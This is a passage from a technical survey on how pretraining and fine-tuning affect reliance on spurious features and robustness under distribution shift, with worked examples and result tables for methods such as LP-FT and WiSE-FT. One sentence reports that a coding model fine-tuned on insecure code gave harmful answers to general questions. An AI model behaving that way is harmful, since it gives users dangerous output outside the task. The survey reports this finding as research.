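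The rule also suggests that a fine-tuning set can be small and narrow as long as it is unbiased, since pretraining can supply the variety. The researchers tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task with sets of just 64 images. Half were CelebA portraits of women, and the other half were copies in which image-editing software had changed blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. The software tended to change skin tone and eye colour too, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair. Within each set, almost nothing except hair colour could predict the label.

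A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was accurate, and it was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples. The pretrained model also generalized better from women to men, as the rule would predict. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited images of women, balanced by hair colour, also worked well, though not as well as fine-tuning on the edited set.

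The method relied on more than the 64 training images. CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do the task to some extent. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 small sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Even so, adding more than 160,000 biased images by training on full CelebA made the classifier less robust.

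### The apparent conflict with Waterbirds

Several studies report that pretraining helps on Waterbirds, even though Waterbirds is an in-support shift and the rule implies that pretraining shouldn't help much. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which included Waterbirds in its tests, found that ordinary training with data augmentation is a strong baseline when it starts from a suitable pretrained model. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models generally have better worst-group accuracy when they are appropriately pretrained and the classes are balanced. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether robustness from pretraining survives fine-tuning.

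Some of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers trained the last layer. The pretrained networks that did so well on Waterbirds in Izmailov and colleagues' study had new heads fitted to group-balanced data. Pretraining supplied the bird features, and the balanced data removed the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose combining the two in this way. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* also separates the two contributions, fitting the head to out-of-distribution data because a head can pick up spurious correlations itself. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s scored only about 60% to 75% on the worst group.

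**Gains that come with accuracy.** Effective robustness also excludes any improvement expected from a more accurate model. On the ImageNetV2 line used earlier, a model that improved from 76.2% to 88.3% on ImageNet would gain about 15 points on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness would still be zero. Pretraining can therefore raise worst-group accuracy a lot without contradicting the rule. Broader findings are also consistent with it. For example, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection* (Naganuma et al., 2025) reports that larger models and larger pretraining datasets improve performance under distribution shift.

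For someone who needs a classifier that works on waterbirds in forests, the unadjusted gain is what matters. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether pretraining reduced reliance on the background in particular. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made the adjustment for CelebA and found little benefit from pretraining, but they didn't test Waterbirds. The adjustment would be difficult there because networks trained from scratch on 4,795 images probably can't match the average accuracy of pretrained ones, so there would be no baseline with comparable accuracy.

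**Changed features.** The other problem is with the theorem itself, which varies the starting weights while holding the inputs fixed. Pretraining changes the inputs that the last layer receives. In the noisy version of the earlier worked example, a fully trained head ends up with these outputs, whatever its initial weights:

- background-heavy representation: 0.17·c + 0.74·s
- bird-heavy representation: 0.96·c + 0.03·s

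The first head gets nearly all mismatched images wrong, and the second gets nearly all of them right. Both were trained on the same images, with a 95% correlation, and the shift is in-support. Within each representation the initial weights make no difference, as the theorem implies, but w* depends on the representation. Pretraining can therefore change how a model handles an in-support shift.

Full fine-tuning can change the pretrained representation. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in diagonal linear networks, perhaps the simplest networks whose features can change. The effective weight β on each input feature is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight (more precisely, the difference between two such products, so β can be negative). Pretraining sets the first-layer weights. Fine-tuning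 then starts with a new second layer and continues until the network fits the new data perfectly.

They prove that, of all the functions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the smallest total penalty, and that the penalty on each feature depends on pretraining. In one limiting case, the penalty is

Σ β_d² / p_d,

where p_d is the size of feature d's weight after pretraining. This has the same form as the penalty that Holstege and colleagues derived for linear probes, with pretraining weight in place of variance. Suppose the bird and the background agree in every training image, so that any two weights adding up to 1 fit the data. If pretraining gave the bird nine times as much weight as the background, fine-tuning ends with 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the background. If pretraining favoured the background instead, these numbers swap.

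This theory supports part of the rule too. A penalty only affects which of the functions that fit the training data is learned. If the data include enough examples of every combination, only one linear function may fit, in which case pretraining has no influence on the result. But when there are fewer examples than features, many functions usually fit, even if the shift is in-support. Pretraining also has no effect in some other limits, such as when the new second-layer weights start very large. Anguita and colleagues measured ordinary generalization rather than reliance on a spurious feature, so their experiments don't test this application directly.

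In the cats-and-dogs experiment by Lim and colleagues, the training set included some light cats and dark dogs, so the shift was in-support, yet pretraining reversed the network's preference for fur colour. Throughout training, the top eigenvectors of the pretrained network's kernel also aligned better with the true labels than with the shortcut labels, which suggests that pretraining had changed which feature was easier to learn. This was an unusually favourable case, but it rules out the strict claim that pretraining can never help with bias in the fine-tuning data.

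**Rare counterexamples.** When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious tint, effective robustness stayed near zero except when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. They suggest that this shift is "close" to out-of-support, so pretraining helps the model extrapolate from the few randomly tinted images. There were roughly 130 of these images per class, which is not especially few. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, so by the same reasoning pretraining could help there too.

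They give the same explanation for Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models learned from a few hundred counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. This is reasonable, but it stretches "extrapolation" to include learning from examples in the training set. It also replaces a sharp distinction with a gradual one, in which pretraining helps less as counterexamples become more common. The experiments by Warstadt and colleagues fit the gradual version well, because models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples before they preferred the linguistic feature.

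The theorem describes weights after training has converged, but real fine-tuning stops sooner. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a low learning rate or for few passes over the data, it kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint, presumably because training hadn't yet erased what the model started with. These settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, so an engineer choosing settings by standard accuracy would reject them.

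Early stopping can't explain the language results, though. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, longer training improved accuracy on misleading pairs, and the training loss on counterexamples took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero. If pretraining had supplied only starting weights that fine-tuning gradually overrode, its benefit should have shrunk with longer training.

The rule therefore seems most reliable when the fine-tuning data contain many counterexamples and the comparison adjusts for accuracy. It is least reliable when counterexamples are scarce and pretraining has made the core feature much easier to learn. Waterbirds meets both of the latter conditions.

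### Biased fine-tuning of newer language models

Recent work on language models also suggests that pretraining doesn't make biased fine-tuning data safe. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of further training on mathematical reasoning, instruction-following and questions about documents. When they raised the degree of spurious correlation in the data from 10% to 90%, the models often, but not always, performed worse. No method was best in every case.

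Sun and Troitskii (2026) tried to remove shortcuts after fine-tuning in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. They subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, split the difference into directions ordered by size, and kept only the largest ones. Across three models and four classification benchmarks, this reduced the performance gap due to spurious features by up to a factor of five. The largest improvement was on CivilComments, where accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Neither discarding other directions nor restricting the size of the update during training explained the effect. This suggests that fine-tuning added much of the reliance on shortcuts, and that at least some of that reliance can be separated from what the model learned about the task. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

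Biased fine-tuning data can also cause failures on new kinds of input. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that reproduce an incidental property of their fine-tuning data on kinds of input absent from that data. For example, a coding model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to general questions. These inputs are out-of-support, so under the rule pretraining should help, but the failure comes from bias in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining will therefore not necessarily protect a model from a shift just because the shift is out-of-support.

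## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

A pretrained network can extrapolate to new kinds of input only if its features still work on those inputs after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the features along directions present in the new training data and leaves other directions unchanged. The head is trained to fit the changed features but is also applied to the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They use it to explain why full fine-tuning often does worse than linear probing out-of-distribution, even though it usually does better in-distribution.

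### Why the features move

Their theory uses a linear feature extractor, so that f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x with d coordinates into k features, and the head v adds up the features with k weights. For squared loss, the gradient with respect to B is

−2 Σ (yᵢ − vᵀBxᵢ) · v xᵢᵀ.

Every term in the gradient ends in a training input xᵢ. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, so the features Bu never change. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem about logistic regression, the weights also keep their starting values in directions missing from the training data. Here Bu stays fixed, but the output vᵀBu still changes whenever v does.

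Every term also contains the current error, yᵢ − vᵀBxᵢ. A new head usually starts with random weights or zeros, so the errors are large at first even if the pretrained features are perfect. Gradient descent reduces them by changing v and B at the same time. Training with very small steps keeps vvᵀ − BBᵀ constant, so a large change in the head v also changes the extractor B.

### An example with two inputs

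Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced a single feature with B = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying this feature by √2 gives exactly y. In all the training inputs, x₂ is zero.

Linear probing keeps B fixed and fits v to the training data, which gives v = √2. The learned weights on the two inputs are then (1, 1). The probe predicts correctly along x₂, even though the training data has no examples there, because the pretrained B already weights x₁ and x₂ equally.

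Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the first entry of B, while the second entry stays at 0.71. With very small steps, v² − |B|² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when the weight on x₁ reaches 1, at v ≈ 0.88 and B ≈ (1.13, 0.71). The learned weights are (1, 0.62), so predictions along x₂ are 38% too small.

The result depends on where the head starts:

| Starting v | Final v | Final B | Learned weights |
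|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | (1, 0.62) |
| 1 | 1.13 | (0.88, 0.71) | (1, 0.80) |
| √2 (the probed head) | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1.94 | (0.52, 0.71) | (1, 1.37) |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. When fine-tuning starts from the probed head, every training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. This is the argument for probing before fine-tuning.

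Early stopping doesn't help. During training, v rises steadily from zero to 0.88, and the weight on x₂ is always 0.71 times v, so this weight never exceeds 0.62 and stopping sooner only makes it smaller. A lower learning rate doesn't help either, since the calculation already assumes infinitely small steps.

### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of features, under three main assumptions:

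- The correct answer is exactly y = v*ᵀB*x for some ideal extractor B* and head v*.
- The pretrained features are good, meaning that B₀ is within a small distance ε of B*, apart from a rotation.
- The shift is large. The training inputs span only part of the input space, and the out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction.

Then at every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution squared error L satisfies

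√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

Here w* = B*ᵀv* is the vector of ideal input weights, and σ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features' directions and the directions missing from training. The starting head v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, which is large for a typical random head and zero for an ideal one.

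The proof shows that fine-tuning cannot predict well in both the training directions and the missing directions at once. The features in the missing directions haven't changed, so good predictions there require a head close to v*. But moving the head that far also changes the features in the training directions, and a head close to v* then gives wrong predictions for those. This holds at every step, so stopping earlier or later does not avoid the error.

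If the pretrained features are perfect and the training inputs are varied enough to determine the head, linear probing has no out-of-distribution error. As the features approach perfection, its out-of-distribution error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. In-distribution, fine-tuning has lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them until a head fits the data exactly, whereas no head on the frozen features can.

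The bound is uninformative when ε is large, because the bracket is then negative. It guarantees errors in only some of the missing directions, although Kumar and colleagues conjecture that errors occur in all of them.

### How fine-tuning can bring the background back

The theorem doesn't involve a spurious feature, but the same arithmetic applies to the bird example. As before, c stands for the bird and s for the background. Suppose pretraining has produced one feature that depends only on the bird, so B = (1, 0), and that the background matches the bird in every image of the new training set.

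A linear probe learns f = c and ignores the background, because the representation doesn't contain it. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 adds the same amount to both entries of B at every step, since c and s are equal in every training image. It ends at v ≈ 0.71 and B ≈ (1.21, 0.21), which gives

f = 0.85·c + 0.15·s.

Pretraining had removed the background from the representation, and fine-tuning put it back. In this example the damage is mild, because the model still classifies mismatched images correctly, with an output of 0.71 instead of 1. If the training set had included some mismatched images, complete training would have ended at f = c.

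The account of simplicity so far has treated the representation as given, but fine-tuning can distort it. Even if pretraining makes the core feature the easy one to learn, a learner that can change the representation can overwrite what made that feature easy. Freezing the representation prevents this.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, a self-supervised method. They chose learning rates and stopping times by in-distribution accuracy. Averaged over the six training sets, in-distribution accuracy was 83% for linear probing and 85% for full fine-tuning. Out-of-distribution accuracy averaged 66% for linear probing and 59% for full fine-tuning.

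| Training data | Test data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| Living-17: 17 animal groups | Other types of the same animals | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| Entity-30: 30 groups, such as fruit | Other types of the same things | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7% | 55.5% |
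| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 45.7% | 27.8% |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten, but three large gaps (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) account for most of the difference in the averages. On the other seven, probing led by only about 1 point on average. DomainNet is also unusual because full fine-tuning was worse there even in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 sketches may be too small.

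To test the prediction about early stopping, they chose the settings for both methods by out-of-distribution accuracy, which an engineer normally couldn't do. That accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, and the better method changed only on the satellite dataset.

The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning will beat probing when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor, and the researchers tested both cases. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely copies CIFAR-10's collection process, fine-tuning beat probing by almost 10 points. It also won narrowly on ImageNetV2, another replica. To test poor features, the researchers used an older MoCo network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. With this network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 images and probing scored 66%, whereas probing had won by more than 4 points with the better network.

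### How far the features moved

If distortion explains these results, fine-tuning should move the features of in-distribution images further than those of out-of-distribution images. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's representation before and after fine-tuning. The table gives average distances, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
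| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 |
| Satellite images | 4.87 | 5.62 |

The prediction held on four of the five datasets, failing only on the satellite images, but the differences were small. In the linear theory, features in the missing directions don't move at all. On Living-17, however, the out-of-distribution features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution ones, evidently because photographs of polar bears share most of their directions with photographs of black bears.

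The effect of the starting head is much clearer. When the researchers started from a head trained by linear probing, the features of in-distribution Living-17 examples moved only about a seventeenth as far as they did with a random head. This supports the claim that a random head causes most of the movement, but the distance alone doesn't show whether the movement was harmful.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

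Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Effective robustness is how much a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the usual level for its standard accuracy. In pretrained networks it rose, peaked partway through training, and then fell. By the end, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights were never significantly above the usual level.

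The networks' accuracy on the shifted images kept rising along with their standard accuracy, but their effective robustness fell, meaning they were losing what had set them apart from ordinary models. At its peak, one network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong.

Feature distortion over time can't explain most of this loss of effective robustness. In the ImageNet experiments, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer of their pretrained networks, so the features couldn't change, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 still vanished. On CIFAR-10, they tried six architectures, and the curves looked much the same whether they trained the whole network or only the head.

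Reducing forgetting didn't help either. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness than it did without them.

A plausible explanation is that the head gradually learns cues specific to the fine-tuning data. This fits OpenAI's results with CLIP, where fitting a linear head to ImageNet labels improved accuracy on ImageNet but not under distribution shift. Simplicity bias alone can produce such a gap, even when the representation is fixed.

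Andreassen and colleagues isolated a change in the features by comparing two copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, one of which had also been fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. They froze both feature extractors and trained only a new head on each for CIFAR-10. The copy with the extra fine-tuning had a peak about 1 point lower, so that fine-tuning must have made the representation slightly worse for this purpose.

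The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Effective robustness disappeared completely on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two tests on which Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did better than probing. Distortion matters more on larger shifts, where the evidence for it is the gap in raw accuracy between probing and full fine-tuning.

### Nonlinear networks and larger heads

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the theory to Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. They approximate fine-tuning by a short period of training in which the neural tangent kernel stays constant. The features of an input x then change by

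η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀδᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training example i. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much a step on xᵢ moves the features of x. For a linear extractor, it is zero when x is perpendicular to the training data, which recovers Kumar and colleagues' result. In a deep network it will rarely be exactly zero, which may be why the out-of-distribution features moved almost as far as the others.

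The formula gives a second reason to probe first. A probed head makes δᵢ small, as in the original theory, and it also tends to have large weights, because larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Doubling V₀ doubles how far the features move but quadruples the effect of that movement on the output. Fine-tuning can therefore make the same correction with half as much movement. The larger weights also make the predicted probabilities less reliable, which a simple rescaling can fix.

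A network can lose its pretrained preferences even when its features hardly move. In the diagonal linear networks of Anguita and colleagues, this happens when the new head's weights start large and equal. These weights make every feature equally quick to learn, so it no longer matters which ones pretraining made prominent. In these networks, the ability to refine features trades off against dependence on pretraining, although small initial weights in the earlier layers allow some of both. A probed head is different because its weights already reflect what the pretrained features are good for.

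### Tasks that need a new feature

Probing first works perfectly in the two-input example because the pretrained feature is complete. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a nonlinear network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. The best head on the existing features differs from the best head on the full set because it compensates for the missing feature. As the network learns that feature, the other head weights must readjust, and if the head and extractor have equal learning rates, the extractor changes along with them.

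In a simulation with 20 known features and one new one, linear probing before fine-tuning only delayed the distortion. By the end, the distortion was about as large as under ordinary full fine-tuning, and test error had risen after initially falling. Training the head much faster than the extractor avoided most of this. In that limit, the researchers prove that the number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the input dimension d but not with the number of features already learned. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of d examples per feature. Full fine-tuning can therefore lose a statistical advantage, even though linear probing can't do the task at all.

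Large changes can also be a symptom of a poor representation rather than the cause of poor generalization. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* describes 278 small Transformers pretrained on the relative positions of cities, differing only in their random seeds. The researchers fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. Networks whose weights changed less tended to generalize better, with a correlation of −0.40.

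Most networks fitted the training task well whether or not they generalized. When the researchers limited how fast the representation could change, networks with poor representations mostly failed to learn even the training task, while those with good ones learned it and generalized. This suggests that unrestricted fine-tuning hides a poor representation by changing it until the network fits the training examples.

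### Language models and robots

Distortion by a random head is a problem mainly for classifiers. A language model fine-tuned to generate text keeps its pretrained output layer, so it has no untrained head to distort the features. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) still tried training the output layer first, before reinforcement learning on the whole model. This sped up training, but apparently for a different reason than probing first helps in supervised learning. The features of different texts were already so similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another) that learning to treat texts differently depended on changing the output layer quickly.

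Robotics engineers often attach untrained modules to pretrained vision-language models. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from a randomly initialized module for producing movements can harm the pretrained network, and blocks them. *Wiring Matters* (2026) measured the harm from adding a head that predicts how objects can be handled. Average success on a set of simulated tasks was 96.2% with the head's gradient blocked and 85.5% with it let through, which was 7.6 points lower than with no head. With the gradient let through, the robot still succeeded every time at tasks that needed little language, such as reaching a unique object, but it got worse at using instructions to tell similar options apart, an ability that came from the vision-language pretraining.

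## Fine-tuning methods that keep pretrained robustness

Full fine-tuning can lose pretrained robustness because it changes the feature extractor while the head is still poor. Proposed remedies include starting from a better head, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, keeping the pretraining loss, penalizing changes to the representation, and training only some of the weights. Researchers have tested most of these methods on images from new sources or in new styles, but have tested far fewer on fine-tuning data with a strong spurious feature.

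### Probing before fine-tuning

LP-FT trains a linear probe first, then fine-tunes all the weights from that starting point, usually with a small learning rate. Engineers had used this sequence before, but not to improve robustness. Across their ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT reached roughly 86% accuracy in-distribution and 69% out-of-distribution, about 1 and 10 points higher than full fine-tuning. It also beat linear probing on both measures. LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning even on CIFAR-10.1, where linear probing had done worse. It also changed the representation 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. LP-FT needs little extra compute, because training a head takes much less than training the whole network.

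LP-FT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks when fine-tuning already starts from a good head. With CLIP, the text vectors of the class names provide one. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started full fine-tuning from this head, and LP-FT scored only about 3 points higher on average across seven shifts.

### When the probed head prefers the simple feature

Probing before fine-tuning protects the pretrained features, but the probed head may still rely on the wrong ones. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested this in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* with a ten-class version of Dominoes. They paired each CIFAR-10 class with an MNIST digit (birds with 2, for example). The picture determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The test images combined pictures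 from STL, a different source, with random digits. The table gives test accuracy, where guessing would score about 10%. All the networks except the one in the first row started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

| Training | Digit matches in 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
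| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

When the digit always matched the label, a network trained from scratch relied almost entirely on the digit, while a linear probe on the pretrained representation relied mostly on the picture. Full fine-tuning lost most of this benefit of pretraining, but LP-FT kept it. With 5% counterexamples, LP-FT improved on the probe, so some change to the features was useful. With fewer counterexamples, its fine-tuning step made the network rely slightly more on the digit.

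The probe also relied on the shortcut. At 100% correlation, it scored 95.1% on STL pictures with matching digits, 18 points higher than on pictures with random digits. Fine-tuning may not correct a head like this, because the gradient for each feature is multiplied by the head's weight on that feature. If the weight is zero, the extractor gets no gradient to improve the feature.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing step in three ways. All three work on the frozen representation z, so they cost little.

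- **Virtual adversarial training** finds the small change δ to z that most alters the predicted probabilities, and penalizes the difference between the predictions for z and z + δ.
- **Uncertainty-driven perturbation** finds the small change that makes the prediction most uncertain, and trains the head on the changed representation with the original label.
- **Averaged heads** are 5 to 20 sparse linear heads, trained together and then averaged, so that the result doesn't depend on one small set of features.

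On the images with random digits, these changes raised LP-FT's accuracy by at least 2 points. Applying the perturbations during fine-tuning instead gave accuracy up to 4 points lower, which fits the explanation about gradients.

The benefit on ordinary datasets was less consistent. Plain LP-FT averaged 86.8% accuracy on the two shifted CIFAR-10 test sets, slightly below the 87.5% from full fine-tuning without probing, while the LP-FT variants averaged between 88.5% and 89.0%. On Living-17 and DomainNet, every variant stayed within a percentage point of plain LP-FT. LP-FT also needed careful settings. On DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of their rate for full fine-tuning.

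### Interpolating the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, left fine-tuning unchanged and averaged the weights afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, computes

θ = (1 − α)·θ_pretrained + α·θ_fine-tuned

separately for every weight in the network. The pretrained model needs a working head, so they used CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

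| Test set | α = 0 (zero-shot) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

If accuracy changed linearly between the two models, the averaged model would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. It beat both figures by more than 5 points and was better than either original model on all six test sets. Moving from α = 0 to α = 0.5 therefore brings all the improvement on ImageNet, and continuing to α = 1 lowers accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points.

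Other values of α added little. The best single value for ImageNet gave 87.1% accuracy, and the best for the shifted datasets gave 77.4%. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

The method adds no training cost, and the final model is no larger or slower than the original. An engineer can also try many values of α without retraining, which is useful because accuracy on ordinary validation images predicts robustness poorly. In one comparison, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points.

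Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a useless network. Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights works because the loss usually stays low along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues observed this pattern but did not prove why it holds. For pretrained networks without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) interpolates between a linear probe and an LP-FT model.

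### How averaging can correct both models

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT correctly classified many shifted images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong. They explain this with an image of a brown dog on grass. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and associates grass with cows, while the other also uses fur and associates brown fur with camels.

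| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but the average is right because they agree about the shape and disagree about everything else. If α is the weight on the second model, the scores are 0.4 for dog, 0.6(1 − α) for cow and 0.6α for camel. The combined model is right for any α between 1/3 and 2/3. (This example averages outputs. For a linear head on a frozen representation, averaging weights gives the same result, but for a whole network it doesn't.)

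On this account, WiSE-FT uses more spurious features rather than removing them, so each one has less influence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could still fail in the worst case. If the pretrained and fine-tuned models both relied on the same background, as they might on Waterbirds, they would make the same errors and averaging wouldn't cancel them.

The two models also need to be about equally confident. If the second model's scores were three times as large, an equal average would give 0.8 for dog and 0.9 for camel, and the prediction would be wrong again. Lin and colleagues report that fine-tuned models are overconfident on shifted images. They reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with softened labels and blended training images, which improved WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points on average across five ImageNet shifts. But when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the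 head, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images than the fine-tuned one. Overconfidence in the fine-tuned model may therefore depend on how much of the network was fine-tuned.

### When the pretrained model is poor

WiSE-FT works best when the pretrained model already does the task reasonably well. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested it on iWildCam in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. CLIP's zero-shot F1 score, which weights every animal species equally, was only 11.0 on new cameras. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 35.6, while interpolating gave 30.8 with α = 0.5 and 33.1 with α = 0.8, the best value they found. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.2 points on the same dataset with a larger CLIP model, so the outcome depends on more than the dataset.

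*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same interpolation to language models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems, aiming to keep the variety of answers a model gives early in training, which later training reduces. The interpolated model solved more competition problems when allowed several attempts and needed less data in later reinforcement learning.

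### Model soups

A model soup averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings, θ = (1/k) Σ θᵢ. Unlike WiSE-FT, it need not include the pretrained weights in the average. The soup runs as fast as a single network, but making it requires training all k networks. Before FLYP, the method described next, the best published result on iWildCam came from a soup of more than 70 fine-tuned models. Using FLYP without a soup, Goyal and colleagues beat that result by 2.3 points in-distribution and 2.7 points out-of-distribution.

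Model Stock is a related method that needs less compute and includes the pretrained weights in the average. In the tests in *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 84.1%, but several other methods did better under distribution shift.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's original training task with classification. Goyal and colleagues kept the original task in a method they called FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain". Each training step turns the labels in the batch into sentences, such as "a photo of a heron", and trains the image and text encoders on the image-sentence pairs as in pretraining. The finished model classifies images the way zero-shot CLIP does.

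Averaged over seven shifted test sets, FLYP beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points and LP-FT by more than 1. It also had higher in-distribution accuracy than either. Adding weight interpolation further raised FLYP's accuracy under distribution shift, to about 2 points above WiSE-FT.

The reason this works is unclear. The method has an obvious flaw, because a batch often contains several images of herons and the loss pushes each one away from the others' sentences, even though they are identical to its own. Correcting this lowered accuracy. Training both extractors with the ordinary classification loss also did worse, and so did using the class sentences as a fixed starting head, so neither change alone explains the gain.

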